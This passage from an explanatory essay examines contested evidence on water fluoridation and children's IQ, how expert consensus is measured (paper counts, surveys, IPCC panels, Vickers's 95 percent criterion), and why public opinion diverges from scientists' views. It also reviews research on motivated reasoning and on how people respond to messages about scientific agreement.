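Other recent evidence looks more favorable to fluoridation but is harder to interpret. *Dental caries in permanent first molars* reports that an index of tooth decay fell by 39.2 percent between 2003 and 2023 in Brazilian state capitals with fluoridated water, and by 16.2 percent in those without it. The paper does not attribute the whole difference to fluoride.

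The central source on high concentrations is the *NTP Monograph on the State of the Science Concerning Fluoride Exposure* (2024), from the National Toxicology Program, a research program within the US health department. Its reviewers found 72 studies of fluoride and children's IQ and rated 19 of them high quality. Of those 19, 18 found lower IQ at higher exposure. The reviewers concluded with "moderate confidence", the second highest of four levels, that exposures such as drinking water above 1.5 mg/L are associated with lower IQ. The program's summary of the work, *Fluoride Exposure*, cautions that an association does not prove cause and effect.

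*Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025) pooled 74 studies, 45 from China and none from the United States, and rated 52 of them as having a high risk of bias. In the 59 studies that compared groups, the more exposed children scored 0.45 standard deviations lower, or about 7 IQ points. The 12 better studies still found a gap of 0.19 standard deviations, or about 3 points, so weak methods probably inflated the larger figure.

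These results matter most where fluoride is naturally high. About 3.5 million Americans get water with more than 1.1 mg/L of natural fluoride, according to Environmental Health News. The federal limit is 4.0 mg/L, according to WaterWorld's *EPA advances expedited fluoride health assessment under Safe Drinking Water Act*. A town could therefore have good reason to remove fluoride even if its neighbor has good reason to add some.

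The National Toxicology Program found too little data to say whether fluoride affects IQ at 0.7 mg/L. The pooled results at low levels are mixed. Taylor and colleagues found no association across seven studies of water below 1.5 mg/L. The three higher-quality studies pointed toward lower IQ, but they covered only 879 children and their margin of error easily included zero. A small association remained for fluoride in urine, which reflects intake from all sources, including food and toothpaste. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children’s IQ* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025), from the same team, emphasizes that the high-quality studies still show an inverse association below 1.5 mg/L. That is a fair description of the urine results, but the water estimate is too uncertain to establish an association.

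Others read the low-dose evidence differently. The European Food Safety Authority's *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* found that two reliable studies that followed children over time showed an association at 0.7 to 1.4 mg/L and two did not. It adds that an apparent loss of 1 to 4 IQ points could result from other differences between families, such as parents' education. In *Fluoride and Neurodevelopmental Hazard Modelling*, Kumar, Moss and colleagues go further and say the public can be reassured, noting that when Calgary stopped fluoridating, IQ scores did not improve and tooth decay got worse.

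The most relevant American evidence comes from Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2026), in *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course*. They used data on 10,317 people who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957 and found no link between fluoridation and IQ at 16, or cognition at four later ages up to 80. But they inferred exposure from local records instead of measuring it, which could hide a small effect. The participants were also born around 1939, several years before any American town added fluoride to its water, so the study provides little evidence about added fluoride during pregnancy. A large effect at 0.7 mg/L now looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible, particularly from exposure before birth.

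Estimates of how much fluoridation saves depend heavily on the assumed dental benefit. Sung Eun Choi and Lisa Simon calculated in 2025 that ending fluoridation across the United States would add about $9.8 billion to dental costs over five years. In England, the LOTUS study of patients aged 12 and over estimated that fluoridation cost about £10 per person over a decade and saved about £22 in public dental treatment. Neither study's estimate includes the cost of any harm to children's development.

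On consent, a supporter of fluoridation can say that it reaches children whose parents cannot afford a dentist, and that those children did not consent to bad teeth either. An opponent can answer that chlorine makes the water fit to drink, whereas fluoride treats the person drinking it, and that anyone who objects has to pay for a filter or bottled water.

### Can more research prolong a dispute?

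In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz (2004) argued that research often deepens disputes that are really about values. Nature is complicated enough, he wrote, that honest researchers in different fields can produce different sound findings, and each side can pick the ones that fit its values. He called this an "excess of objectivity". At Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, scientists estimated for a decade or more that 0.1 to 1 millimeter of water seeped through the rock each year. After researchers tested the rock in a newly drilled tunnel, outside experts put the range at 1 to 30 millimeters.

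For comparison, Sarewitz uses the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where the disputed fact was just a number of votes. George W. Bush's certified lead was 537, and officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted because they seemed to show too many votes or none. An unofficial recount sponsored by the Miami Herald found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. Experts would have had to choose those criteria to settle the count. A legal and political process that most people accepted ended the dispute in 36 days.

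Fluoridation fits this account quite well. A toxicologist and a dentist could each be right about their own field and still recommend opposite policies. Legislatures in Maine, New Hampshire, Montana and North Dakota had access to the toxicology program's review and Chen's ruling, as everyone did, and rejected bans like those in Utah and Florida, according to Beveridge & Diamond. ADA News' *National Toxicology Program releases fluoride exposure monograph* reports that the American Dental Association read the same review and kept its endorsement. The review did not assess dental benefits, and an EPA official quoted in Newsmax's *EPA Moves to Review Fluoride in Drinking Water* (2026) said the agency's own assessment "will not consider beneficial effects" either. In WaterWorld's *AWWA, AMWA urge EPA to broaden fluoride health review before revising standards*, water utilities object to this omission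 and say the EPA also assumes a consensus on risks to the brain that does not exist.

Sarewitz was too pessimistic about what research can settle. One of his examples was a mismatch between satellite and surface records of global warming, and within a few years researchers had traced most of it to errors in the satellite data. But he correctly predicted that resolving the mismatch would not end the political fight over climate. Research can settle a factual part of a dispute while the rest continues, and how much that helps depends on why people disagree. Clear proof that fluoride is harmful at 0.7 mg/L would change the minds of most people who support fluoridation for the sake of children's health, but proof that it is safe would not answer a resident who objects to treatment without consent.

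## How is expert agreement measured, and how much of it settles a question?

Few people who ask whether vaccines cause autism will read the studies, and no scientist has time to master all the evidence on climate change, so most people rely on what experts agree on. To find out what that is, researchers count published papers or survey scientists, and governments ask panels of experts to write assessments. All three methods have been applied to climate change, and they lead to the same main conclusion but different numbers.

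### Counting papers

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts of 928 papers on "global climate change". None rejected the view that human activity is causing most of the current warming. She counted 75 percent as endorsing it, including papers on the impacts of climate change or on reducing emissions, which she assumed accepted it implicitly.

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, used a much larger sample and stricter rules. Volunteers from the website Skeptical Science rated 11,944 abstracts, with two raters per abstract, without seeing the authors' names or the journal. Two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming. The famous 97 percent figure is the share of the remaining third that endorsed human-caused warming. When the team applied its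 rules to the abstracts from Oreskes's search, it again found no rejections but counted only 28 percent as endorsements.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, drew a random sample from 88,125 papers published since 2012. They found four skeptical papers among 2,718. Their main figure counts every other paper as part of the consensus, including those that took no position.

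| Study | Abstracts | Endorsed | No position | Rejected | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 | 75% | 25% | 0 | No paper disagreed |
| Cook and colleagues | 11,944 | 32.6% | 66.4% | 0.7% | 97.1%, leaving out silent papers |
| Lynas and colleagues | 2,718 | 31% | 69% | 0.15% | 99.85%, counting silence as agreement |

The last two studies found nearly the same share of explicit and implicit endorsements, so most of the difference between their headline figures comes from how they counted papers that took no position on the cause of warming. Lynas and colleagues argue that researchers who doubted human-caused warming would be unlikely to publish many studies of its effects without mentioning their doubt. This is plausible for papers on impacts, but a paper on measuring the thickness of polar ice may take no position because the cause of warming is irrelevant to it. When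 papers that take no position are excluded, Lynas and colleagues' figure is 99.53 percent.

Some critics of Cook and colleagues put the consensus at 0.3 percent, in a comment reproduced by Ikon London Magazine. They counted only abstracts that explicitly state that humans caused more than half of the warming. By that standard, biologists would have no consensus on evolution, since few of them restate it in their abstracts. But the critics had noticed a real ambiguity. The 97 percent includes papers that state that humans contribute to warming without stating how much, which is a weaker claim than that humans cause most of it.

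The economist Richard Tol objected to the procedure instead. His *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) notes that the study did not test for systematic differences between raters or explain how it kept them independent. The raters all accepted the consensus, and the two ratings of an abstract's position initially differed a third of the time. Cook and colleagues partly addressed this by asking authors to rate their own papers. Only 14 percent replied, and of the papers that took a position, they rated 97.2 percent as endorsements. Tol himself has said he has little reason to doubt that the consensus is correct.

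Paper counts have other weaknesses that rating the papers better would not fix. A prolific author counts many times, and a paper still counts after its author has changed her mind. The method also works badly for a narrow claim that no abstract states.

### Surveying scientists

A survey can ask about the exact claim that matters, but the surveyors must first choose whom to ask. In a survey from about 2008, described by the Pew Research Center, 82 percent of Earth scientists said human activity was a significant factor in rising temperatures. Among those with the most direct climate expertise, the figure was 98 percent, but that group had fewer than 80 people. According to Physics World, William Anderegg and colleagues considered only researchers who had written climate assessments or signed public statements on the subject, and ranked them by publications. Only one of the top 50 was unconvinced.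 People who sign public statements may hold firmer views than their colleagues, so this sample may exaggerate how sharply opinion divides.

A narrow definition of expertise excludes people who don't know the evidence, but it can also exclude informed critics. A survey of professional astrologers, for example, would find a strong consensus in favor of astrology. A broad definition avoids this problem but lets in people whose training is irrelevant. The Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, has listed more than 1,000 dissenting "scientists", including surgeons and civil engineers. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, point out that under so broad a definition the world has at least 10 million scientists, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99 percent agreement. The list is still effective publicity.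 In *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, Hawks recounts a warning from the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson that opponents can easily discredit an appeal to consensus by finding a few scientists who disagree.

### Assessment panels

The philosopher James Ladyman told Coda Story that scientific institutions normally take a position by appointing a committee to study the evidence and write a report, rather than by polling their members. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, runs a very large version of this process. Its authors use two scales to express uncertainty.

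The *confidence* scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and combines two judgments. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. On the *likelihood* scale, which expresses probability, "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, "extremely likely" at least 95 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent.

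Someone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. She might also give 50 percent for an unfamiliar coin that could be bent, but with little confidence. A rainfall forecast can be uncertain in either way, and a reader deciding whether to wait for more research needs to know which.

The scales also let readers follow a conclusion over time. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it called it "extremely likely" that humans were the dominant cause. In 2021 it called human warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land "unequivocal". The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found, however, that ordinary readers often take "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90 percent, so an assistant quoting the IPCC should give the number too.

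A panel weighs good studies more heavily than bad ones, which a count of papers cannot do. But its conclusions depend on who its members are, and members who must agree on a text may leave out points they disagree on. In 2007, the IPCC excluded possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow from its main sea-level projections because it considered the research too immature to support an estimate. A reader who looked only at the projected range could easily have underestimated the risk.

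### Is 95 percent enough?

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a scientific claim will last if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact and their community is large, international and diverse. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he says that nobody has ever overturned a claim that met these conditions. He argues that such a community reaches this level of agreement only when the evidence is enormous, so outsiders can rely on the agreement instead of evaluating the evidence themselves.

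The historical claim is hard to test because nobody surveyed the world's scientists in 1850 or 1930. Historians must estimate what a survey would have found, and they already know which theories failed. Vickers has a reasonable answer for the well-known reversal on continental drift. Many American, British and Australian geologists dismissed the theory in the 1930s, but South African geologists were more open to it, so the international community was not united. Still, defenders of the claim may be tempted to answer every counterexample by saying that the community was not quite diverse enough.

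Vickers is also trying to set up an Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus. In 2022, he sent scientists at Durham University the first question he tried, which was whether colors exist in the external world. He expected agreement, but the question started an argument about what the words meant.

The institute's pilot survey in June 2023 used a plainer statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, and 6,807 (34 percent) replied, a high rate for such a survey. Of those who replied, 93.2 percent agreed. That is below Vickers's own threshold, even though the claim is about as secure as any in medicine.

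Physicists agreed at almost the same rate as everyone else, so lack of expertise does not explain the shortfall. The wording explains some of it. At CONICET, Argentina's national research council, only 78 percent agreed. When the team asked scientists there again, with a Spanish sentence saying the evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, more than 99 percent of 143 respondents agreed. The percentage also depends on whether neutral replies count. Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend comparing new results with the score for a claim known to be secure, instead of using a fixed cutoff. This is sensible, so a developer should not program an assistant to call a question settled at 95 percent and open at 94.

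The team has since surveyed astrobiologists, who study the possibility of life beyond Earth. Durham University's *Do aliens exist?* reports that 86.6 percent of 521 respondents agreed in 2024 that extraterrestrial life probably exists. The team ran two more surveys after widely reported announcements in 2025. *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, by Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, found that 6.6 percent agreed that scientists had probably found life on the planet K2-18b, while 65.3 percent disagreed. For a rock on Mars, 15.1 percent agreed and 44.6 percent disagreed. Such surveys could quickly correct exaggerated headlines, and the team plans to repeat both in 2028. The institute itself (IASC) lists 80 institutions that have provisionally agreed to take part, but in November 2025 Durham University's *Project led by Professor Peter Vickers' Gains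 International Spotlight in French Magazine* still described the project as an attempt to set the institute up.

### When does agreement reflect knowledge?

Astrobiologists agree strongly that alien life exists, although nobody has observed any. They may well be right, but they all reason from much the same facts about the number of planets and the history of life on Earth, so surveying 500 more of them would not reveal any flaw in that reasoning.

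The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in 2013 that a consensus is good evidence only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Researchers might also agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common enemy. He gave three conditions that together make such explanations unlikely:

- *Social calibration*: the researchers use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, so that they really are agreeing on one claim.
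- *Apparent consilience of evidence*: several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim.
- *Social diversity*: the people who agree differ in background and interests, so no single prejudice or incentive is likely to explain their agreement.

The consensus on human-caused warming does well on all three counts. Thermometers, satellites, ocean measurements and the physics of carbon dioxide all support it, and scientists in countries with opposed interests in oil accept it. Vridar's *How to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025) explains a further condition from the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, that the agreement must be free of coercion. Soviet biologists publicly agreed with Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity when they could lose their jobs or their freedom for dissenting.

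A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows why it matters whether experts judge independently. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each expert has a 60 percent chance of being right. If the experts judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the chance that it is right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. But if 99 experts belong to equally large groups, and everyone in a group repeats the judgment of one source that is also right 60 percent of the time, the majority of experts is only as reliable as the majority of those sources.

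| Independent sources behind the 99 experts | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 99 | 98% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 1 | 60% |

With nine sources, the 99 experts are exactly as reliable as nine people would be.

Even a small chance that experts copied their answer can weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose ten experts, each right 60 percent of the time, all answer yes to a question where yes and no were equally probable beforehand. If they judged independently, the chance of ten yeses is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, when yes is right and 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, when it is wrong, so the probability that yes is right rises to 98 percent. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that they all repeated a single source, which is also right 60 percent of the time. The chance of ten yeses is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.006, or about 0.065, when yes is right and about 0.040 when it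 is wrong, so the probability that yes is right is only 62 percent. Independent experts this fallible would rarely all agree, so their unanimity suggests that they copied.

Real experts are often right much more than 60 percent of the time, and someone who checks a colleague's work before accepting it adds more evidence than someone who just repeats it. But the calculation is still a good reason to count lines of evidence before counting people. The evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is strong because researchers in different countries, using different records, failed to find one. If an assistant finds the same claim on fifty websites, and all fifty took it from one press release, it has much less evidence than it seems to.

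### Tests a layperson can use

When experts disagree, a layperson usually cannot judge their technical arguments. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she might use instead: how well each expert answers the other's objections, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman warned that additional experts add no evidence if they would follow their leader whether he was right or wrong. He thought track records especially useful, because an outsider can often check a prediction she could never have made, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse.

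In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed tests that someone with ordinary schooling and web access could apply. People would judge whether a speaker has relevant training and research, is honest, and is *epistemically responsible*, meaning that he submits his work to other experts and answers their criticism instead of repeating a refuted claim. They would then check whether the experts who pass these tests agree.

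Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper started the scare about the MMR vaccine, fails these tests badly. He had not disclosed that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers were paying him, and in 2010 the British medical regulator found that he had acted dishonestly. A parent can learn this without understanding immunology. But the tests are more useful for identifying people to ignore than for determining who is right, because an honest and careful expert can still be mistaken.

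### Economics and nutrition

In some fields, experts agree on one question and divide on the next. The University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of leading economists. In 2012, only 2 percent agreed that limits on rent increases had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing in cities that used them. In 2013, about a third agreed that raising the American minimum wage to $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, about a third disagreed, and most of the others were uncertain. Yet nearly half thought the increase would be desirable policy, and only about a tenth disagreed. Economists who disagree about a policy's effect on jobs can still endorse it, because they weigh possible job losses against higher pay. An assistant should therefore report the panel's view of the policy separately from its view of the facts.

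Nutrition researchers agree that industrial trans fats cause heart disease, but they disagree about red meat. In 2015 the WHO's cancer research agency classified red meat as probably carcinogenic. Four years later an international panel of 14 members, most of them researchers, reviewed the evidence and voted 11 to 3 to advise adults to keep eating as much red meat as they already did. The panel called this a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence, but prominent nutrition scientists were furious about it.

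The agency asked whether meat can cause cancer, while the panel asked what people should eat, and the two groups used different standards of evidence. Randomized trials that control people's diets for decades are rarely practical, so nutrition researchers depend heavily on studies that observe what people choose to eat. The panel gave such studies much less weight than many nutrition scientists do, and it also considered how much people enjoy meat. Miller's condition of social calibration is therefore not met, and a poll combining the two groups would not show which standard is right. An assistant can still say that people who eat more processed meat have higher rates of bowel cancer, and that experts disagree about how confident to be that the meat is the cause.

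## Where do experts and the public disagree, and why do facts become partisan?

Even when scientists largely agree, much of the public may not share their view. Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) compared how 2,002 American adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a society for scientists of every field, answered the same questions. The two groups' answers differed on all 13 topics, four of which are shown below.

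| Position, as asked in 2014 | Public | Scientists | Gap in points | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified (GM) foods are generally safe to eat | 37% | 88% | 51 | Fact |
| Humans have evolved over time | 65% | 98% | 33 | Fact |
| Favor building more nuclear power plants | 45% | 65% | 20 | Policy |
| All children should have to get vaccines such as MMR | 68% | 86% | 18 | Policy |

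The first two gaps are disagreements about facts, but the last two are harder to interpret. For example, someone can think reactors are safe and still prefer cheaper power. Scientists were not simply keener on technology, since they were less likely than the public to favor more offshore drilling (32 percent against 52) or more fracking (31 against 39).

Most AAAS members are not specialists in any one of these subjects. This made little difference on climate change, where 87 percent of all the scientists and 89 percent of the earth scientists said human activity was the main cause. A survey of toxicologists might not produce exactly 88 percent on GM food, but a result anywhere near 37 percent would be surprising.

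### Newer polls, and how wording changes them

The newer polls cover only the public, so they show how opinion has moved but not how large the gap with scientists is now.

Support among Americans for building more nuclear plants rose from 43 percent in 2020 to about six in ten in 2025, according to Pew Research Center, with similar increases in both parties. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* found that 61 percent favored using nuclear energy. But Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that only 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on it, and 53 percent opposed building a plant in their area. A person can consistently favor nuclear energy without wanting more emphasis on it or a plant nearby, so none of these numbers is the true level of support.

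Gallup's *Evolution, Creationism, Intelligent Design* (2024) lets people choose whether humans evolved with God's guidance, evolved with God having no part, or were created by God "pretty much in their present form" within the last 10,000 years or so. Between 1982 and 2024, the share choosing creation fell from 44 to 37 percent, and the share choosing evolution without God rose from 9 to 24 percent. In July 2026, Research Co. (2026) found that 39 percent thought God had definitely or probably created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so.

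These figures also depend on how the question is worded. In an experiment that Pew published in 2019, 31 percent of Americans denied that humans had evolved when the interviewer asked about evolution first and God's role afterward. When a single question included the option that God had guided evolution, only 18 percent denied it. Some religious people had apparently denied evolution in the first version because it gave them no better way to express their belief in God.

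Attitudes to vaccines show the difference between fact and policy. Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) found that 84 percent of adults said the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh its risks, but only 69 percent wanted schools to require it. Among Republicans, the figures were 78 and 52 percent. At least 26 percent of Republicans therefore think the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks but don't want schools to require it, so using support for the requirement to measure belief in the vaccine would greatly overestimate disbelief.

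There is less recent polling on GM food. According to WILL's *Americans Don't Trust Scientists' Take On Food Issues*, Pew found in 2016 that about four in ten Americans thought GM food was worse for people's health. Two years earlier, 57 percent had called it unsafe. Opinion may have softened, but the two questions were also different, and many people have no firm view. When Pew surveyed 20 countries and territories in 2020 and let people answer that they didn't know enough about GM food to judge its safety, a median of 37 percent did.

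Fluoridation looks similar. In a poll reported in ADA News' *ADA reaffirms commitment to community water fluoridation amid JAMA Pediatrics report*, 92 percent of responding dentists supported it. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Split on Fluoridation* (2026), 43 percent of the public supported it, 26 percent opposed it, and the rest had no preference. When asked about its effect on public health, a factual question, 17 percent called the effect negative and 35 percent were not sure. Much of the gap between dentists and the public therefore consists of people who have not made up their minds.

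### Do people just lack the facts?

The simplest explanation, that scientists know more, accounts for only part of the gap on GM food. In Pew's 2014 survey, 49 percent of college graduates thought it safe, compared with 37 percent of all adults and 88 percent of scientists.

In a 2019 study, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people in the United States, France and Germany how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them a true-or-false test on science and genetics. The strongest opponents scored lowest and rated their own understanding highest. Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers’ knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found something similar in South Korea, where consumers who overestimated their knowledge saw more risk and less benefit in GM food than others did. These consumers had also seen more negative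 information about it, which may help explain why they felt well informed.

*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, a British survey, found that people with strongly positive attitudes toward genetics rated their understanding highly, as strong opponents did. Unlike the opponents, the supporters were justified in their confidence.

Ignorance explains much less of the public's disagreement with scientists about climate change and evolution. Fernbach's team did not find the same pattern for climate change. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who knew more about GM food were more likely to accept that it is safe, but people who knew more about global warming were less likely to accept that humans cause it. On evolution, nearly half of the Americans who told Pew in 2014 that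 humans had always existed in their present form also said that scientists generally agree humans evolved.

A 2012 survey experiment by the National Science Foundation separated knowledge of evolution from acceptance of it. 48 percent of Americans said yes when asked whether humans developed from earlier species of animals, but 72 percent did when the question began with "according to the theory of evolution". About a quarter of the public seems to have known the scientific answer without accepting it.

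### Distrust and differing values

People can know what scientists believe and still doubt their honesty or competence. In 2014, 67 percent of Americans said that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. People who think this can logically ignore scientists' reassurances. If they have made a mistake, it is in underestimating how much scientists know.

Distrust of vaccine research is partisan. Pew found in 2025 that 45 percent of Republicans thought drug companies' interests influenced research on childhood vaccines most of the time, compared with 22 percent of Democrats. Thirty-five percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats thought the best available evidence influenced it most of the time. Such distrust is hard to reduce. In a 2025 study of 7,800 Americans, Vukašin Gligorić and colleagues tried five short interventions meant to raise conservatives' trust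 in scientists, and none of them worked.

Distrust may be a result of disagreement as well as a cause of it. Someone who has decided that a vaccine is dangerous will think less of the researchers who call it safe. People's loyalties are also less exclusive than this account suggests. Among supporters of "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), the movement associated with Kennedy, 74 percent told Annenberg they were confident in what he says about fluoride, but 68 percent were also confident in the American Dental Association, which says the opposite.

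Differing values explain a good part of the policy gaps. In Pew's 2025 survey, 71 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats wanted parents of young children to have a major role in vaccine policy. No clinical trial could show which group is right. But values alone can't explain why people with different politics disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, because believing in parental authority doesn't commit anyone to an answer. In YouGov's *What Americans think of childhood vaccinations*, 34 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats said it was definitely or probably true that research had shown that vaccines cause autism.

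### When a fact becomes a badge

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, proposed that people often judge evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group, a tendency he called *identity-protective cognition*. He pointed out that this can make sense for the individual. One voter's beliefs about the climate have no noticeable effect on it, but a rancher who says she accepts human-caused warming could lose friends.

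In 2012, Kahan and his colleagues tested whether ignorance causes disagreement about climate change. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate its risk from 0 to 10, and tested their scientific knowledge and *numeracy*, the ability to reason with numbers. They also sorted the participants by outlook. "Hierarchical individualists" respect traditional authority and dislike collective interference with individual choices, while "egalitarian communitarians" tend toward the opposite views. The two groups were furthest apart among the people who scored best on the tests, where they should have been closest if ignorance caused the disagreement. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians and with less concern among hierarchical individualists.

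This was only a correlation, and the high scorers may have read different material as well as reasoning differently about it. So Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran an experiment on 1,111 adults in which everyone worked from the same numbers. Some of them saw results from a trial of a skin cream, and others saw the same figures as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a version of the problem:

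| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. Comparing the proportions in the table suggests that gun control decreases crime, but people can easily conclude the opposite because 223 is larger than 107. The researchers could make the correct answer favor either side by swapping the column headings.

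On the skin cream version of the problem, numerate people did much better than others. On the gun ban version, Kahan's team estimated that partisans with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to get the problem right when the answer suited their politics. For highly numerate partisans, the difference was 45 points. Kahan argued that people who are good with numbers check the table carefully only when they dislike their first impression.

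If this is right, teaching people more science and mathematics could make them better at defending what their party already believes. This would also be a problem for any method of classifying questions that relies on what well-informed citizens think.

### Do the experiments hold up?

The most striking part of this result has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. People were again more accurate when the answer suited their politics, but those with higher numeracy were more accurate whether it suited them or not, and their bias was no worse. A preregistered 2021 replication by Emil Persson and colleagues also found no clear sign that bias grows with numeracy. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated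 Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, which were among the most partisan subjects in the country. The two parties did about equally well on all of them.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a different problem. In many of these studies, researchers ask participants to rate how convincing a piece of evidence is and treat a difference between the parties' ratings as a sign of bias. But the parties usually start with different beliefs, which should lead even unbiased people to rate the evidence differently.

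Suppose two people read a study reporting that a gun ban reduced crime. Both think there is a 50 percent chance that the study is sound, in which case it reports the truth, and a 50 percent chance that it is worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss. The first reader was already 90 percent confident that such bans reduce crime, and the second was only 10 percent confident. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the study is sound is now:

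- for the first reader, (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 64 percent
- for the second reader, (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 17 percent

Both applied the same rule and moved toward the study's conclusion. The first is now 96 percent confident that bans reduce crime, and the second is 25 percent confident. Even so, each may suspect the other of dismissing evidence for political reasons.

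This objection is weaker against the gun-ban problem, where participants only have to say what a table shows, not whether they believe it. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured their participants' prior beliefs, and political alignment still affected accuracy after controlling for those beliefs. The objection also doesn't explain where the initial beliefs came from. Someone who copied her initial beliefs from her party will reach a badly biased conclusion even if she reasons perfectly from then on.

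Some partisan answers are not sincere beliefs. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the parties tend to answer differently, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half, and adding a small payment for answering "don't know" reduced it by about 80 percent. Many people had apparently answered to support their party, or guessed in its favor. A larger set of experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in 2023 tested 3,364 Americans with true and false political headlines, and payment reduced partisan bias by only about 30 percent.

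Neither team tested beliefs that people act on even when doing so could hurt them. Parents who skip or delay vaccines are much more likely than others to believe the claim about autism, and it would be strange to put a child at risk of measles just to show support for a party. So insincerity probably explains less of what people say about vaccines than of what they say about unemployment.

Politics affects how people interpret evidence (identity-protective cognition), but by less than the early experiments suggested, and education does not generally make the effect worse. This effect can't explain the largest gap in Pew's comparison, because in 2016 Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely (39 and 40 percent) to think GM food was bad for people's health. Lee Rainie, who worked on the 2015 report, told PBS for *Study reveals wide opinion differences* that there were no broad patterns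 across the issues and "no single explanation".

Politics is by far the best explanation for sudden changes, however. In 2020, 65 percent of Republicans wanted the country to give wind and solar power priority over fossil fuels. By March 2026 only 28 percent did, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). That drop could reflect a reasonable change in priorities, but the share of Republicans who consider wind power better for the environment than most other sources also fell by 12 points over five years, although wind turbines had not become more polluting. The share of Republicans who say the MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks fell from 91 percent in 2016 to 78 percent in 2025, with no discovery about the vaccine that could account for it. Ignorance and deep values don't change that quickly in only one party, but what party leaders and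 friendly media say can.

### Telling people that scientists agree

If people underestimate how far scientists agree, correcting them might be an easy way to change their minds. Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, found that Americans gave higher estimates of agreement on climate change when the message they read included a number than when it didn't. In the experiment reported in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed and others that only 63 percent did. The experiment also used similar messages about GM food. People who revised their estimate of the consensus tended to revise their own beliefs too.

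*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test so far, with 10,527 participants recruited online. One group read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88 percent agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither.

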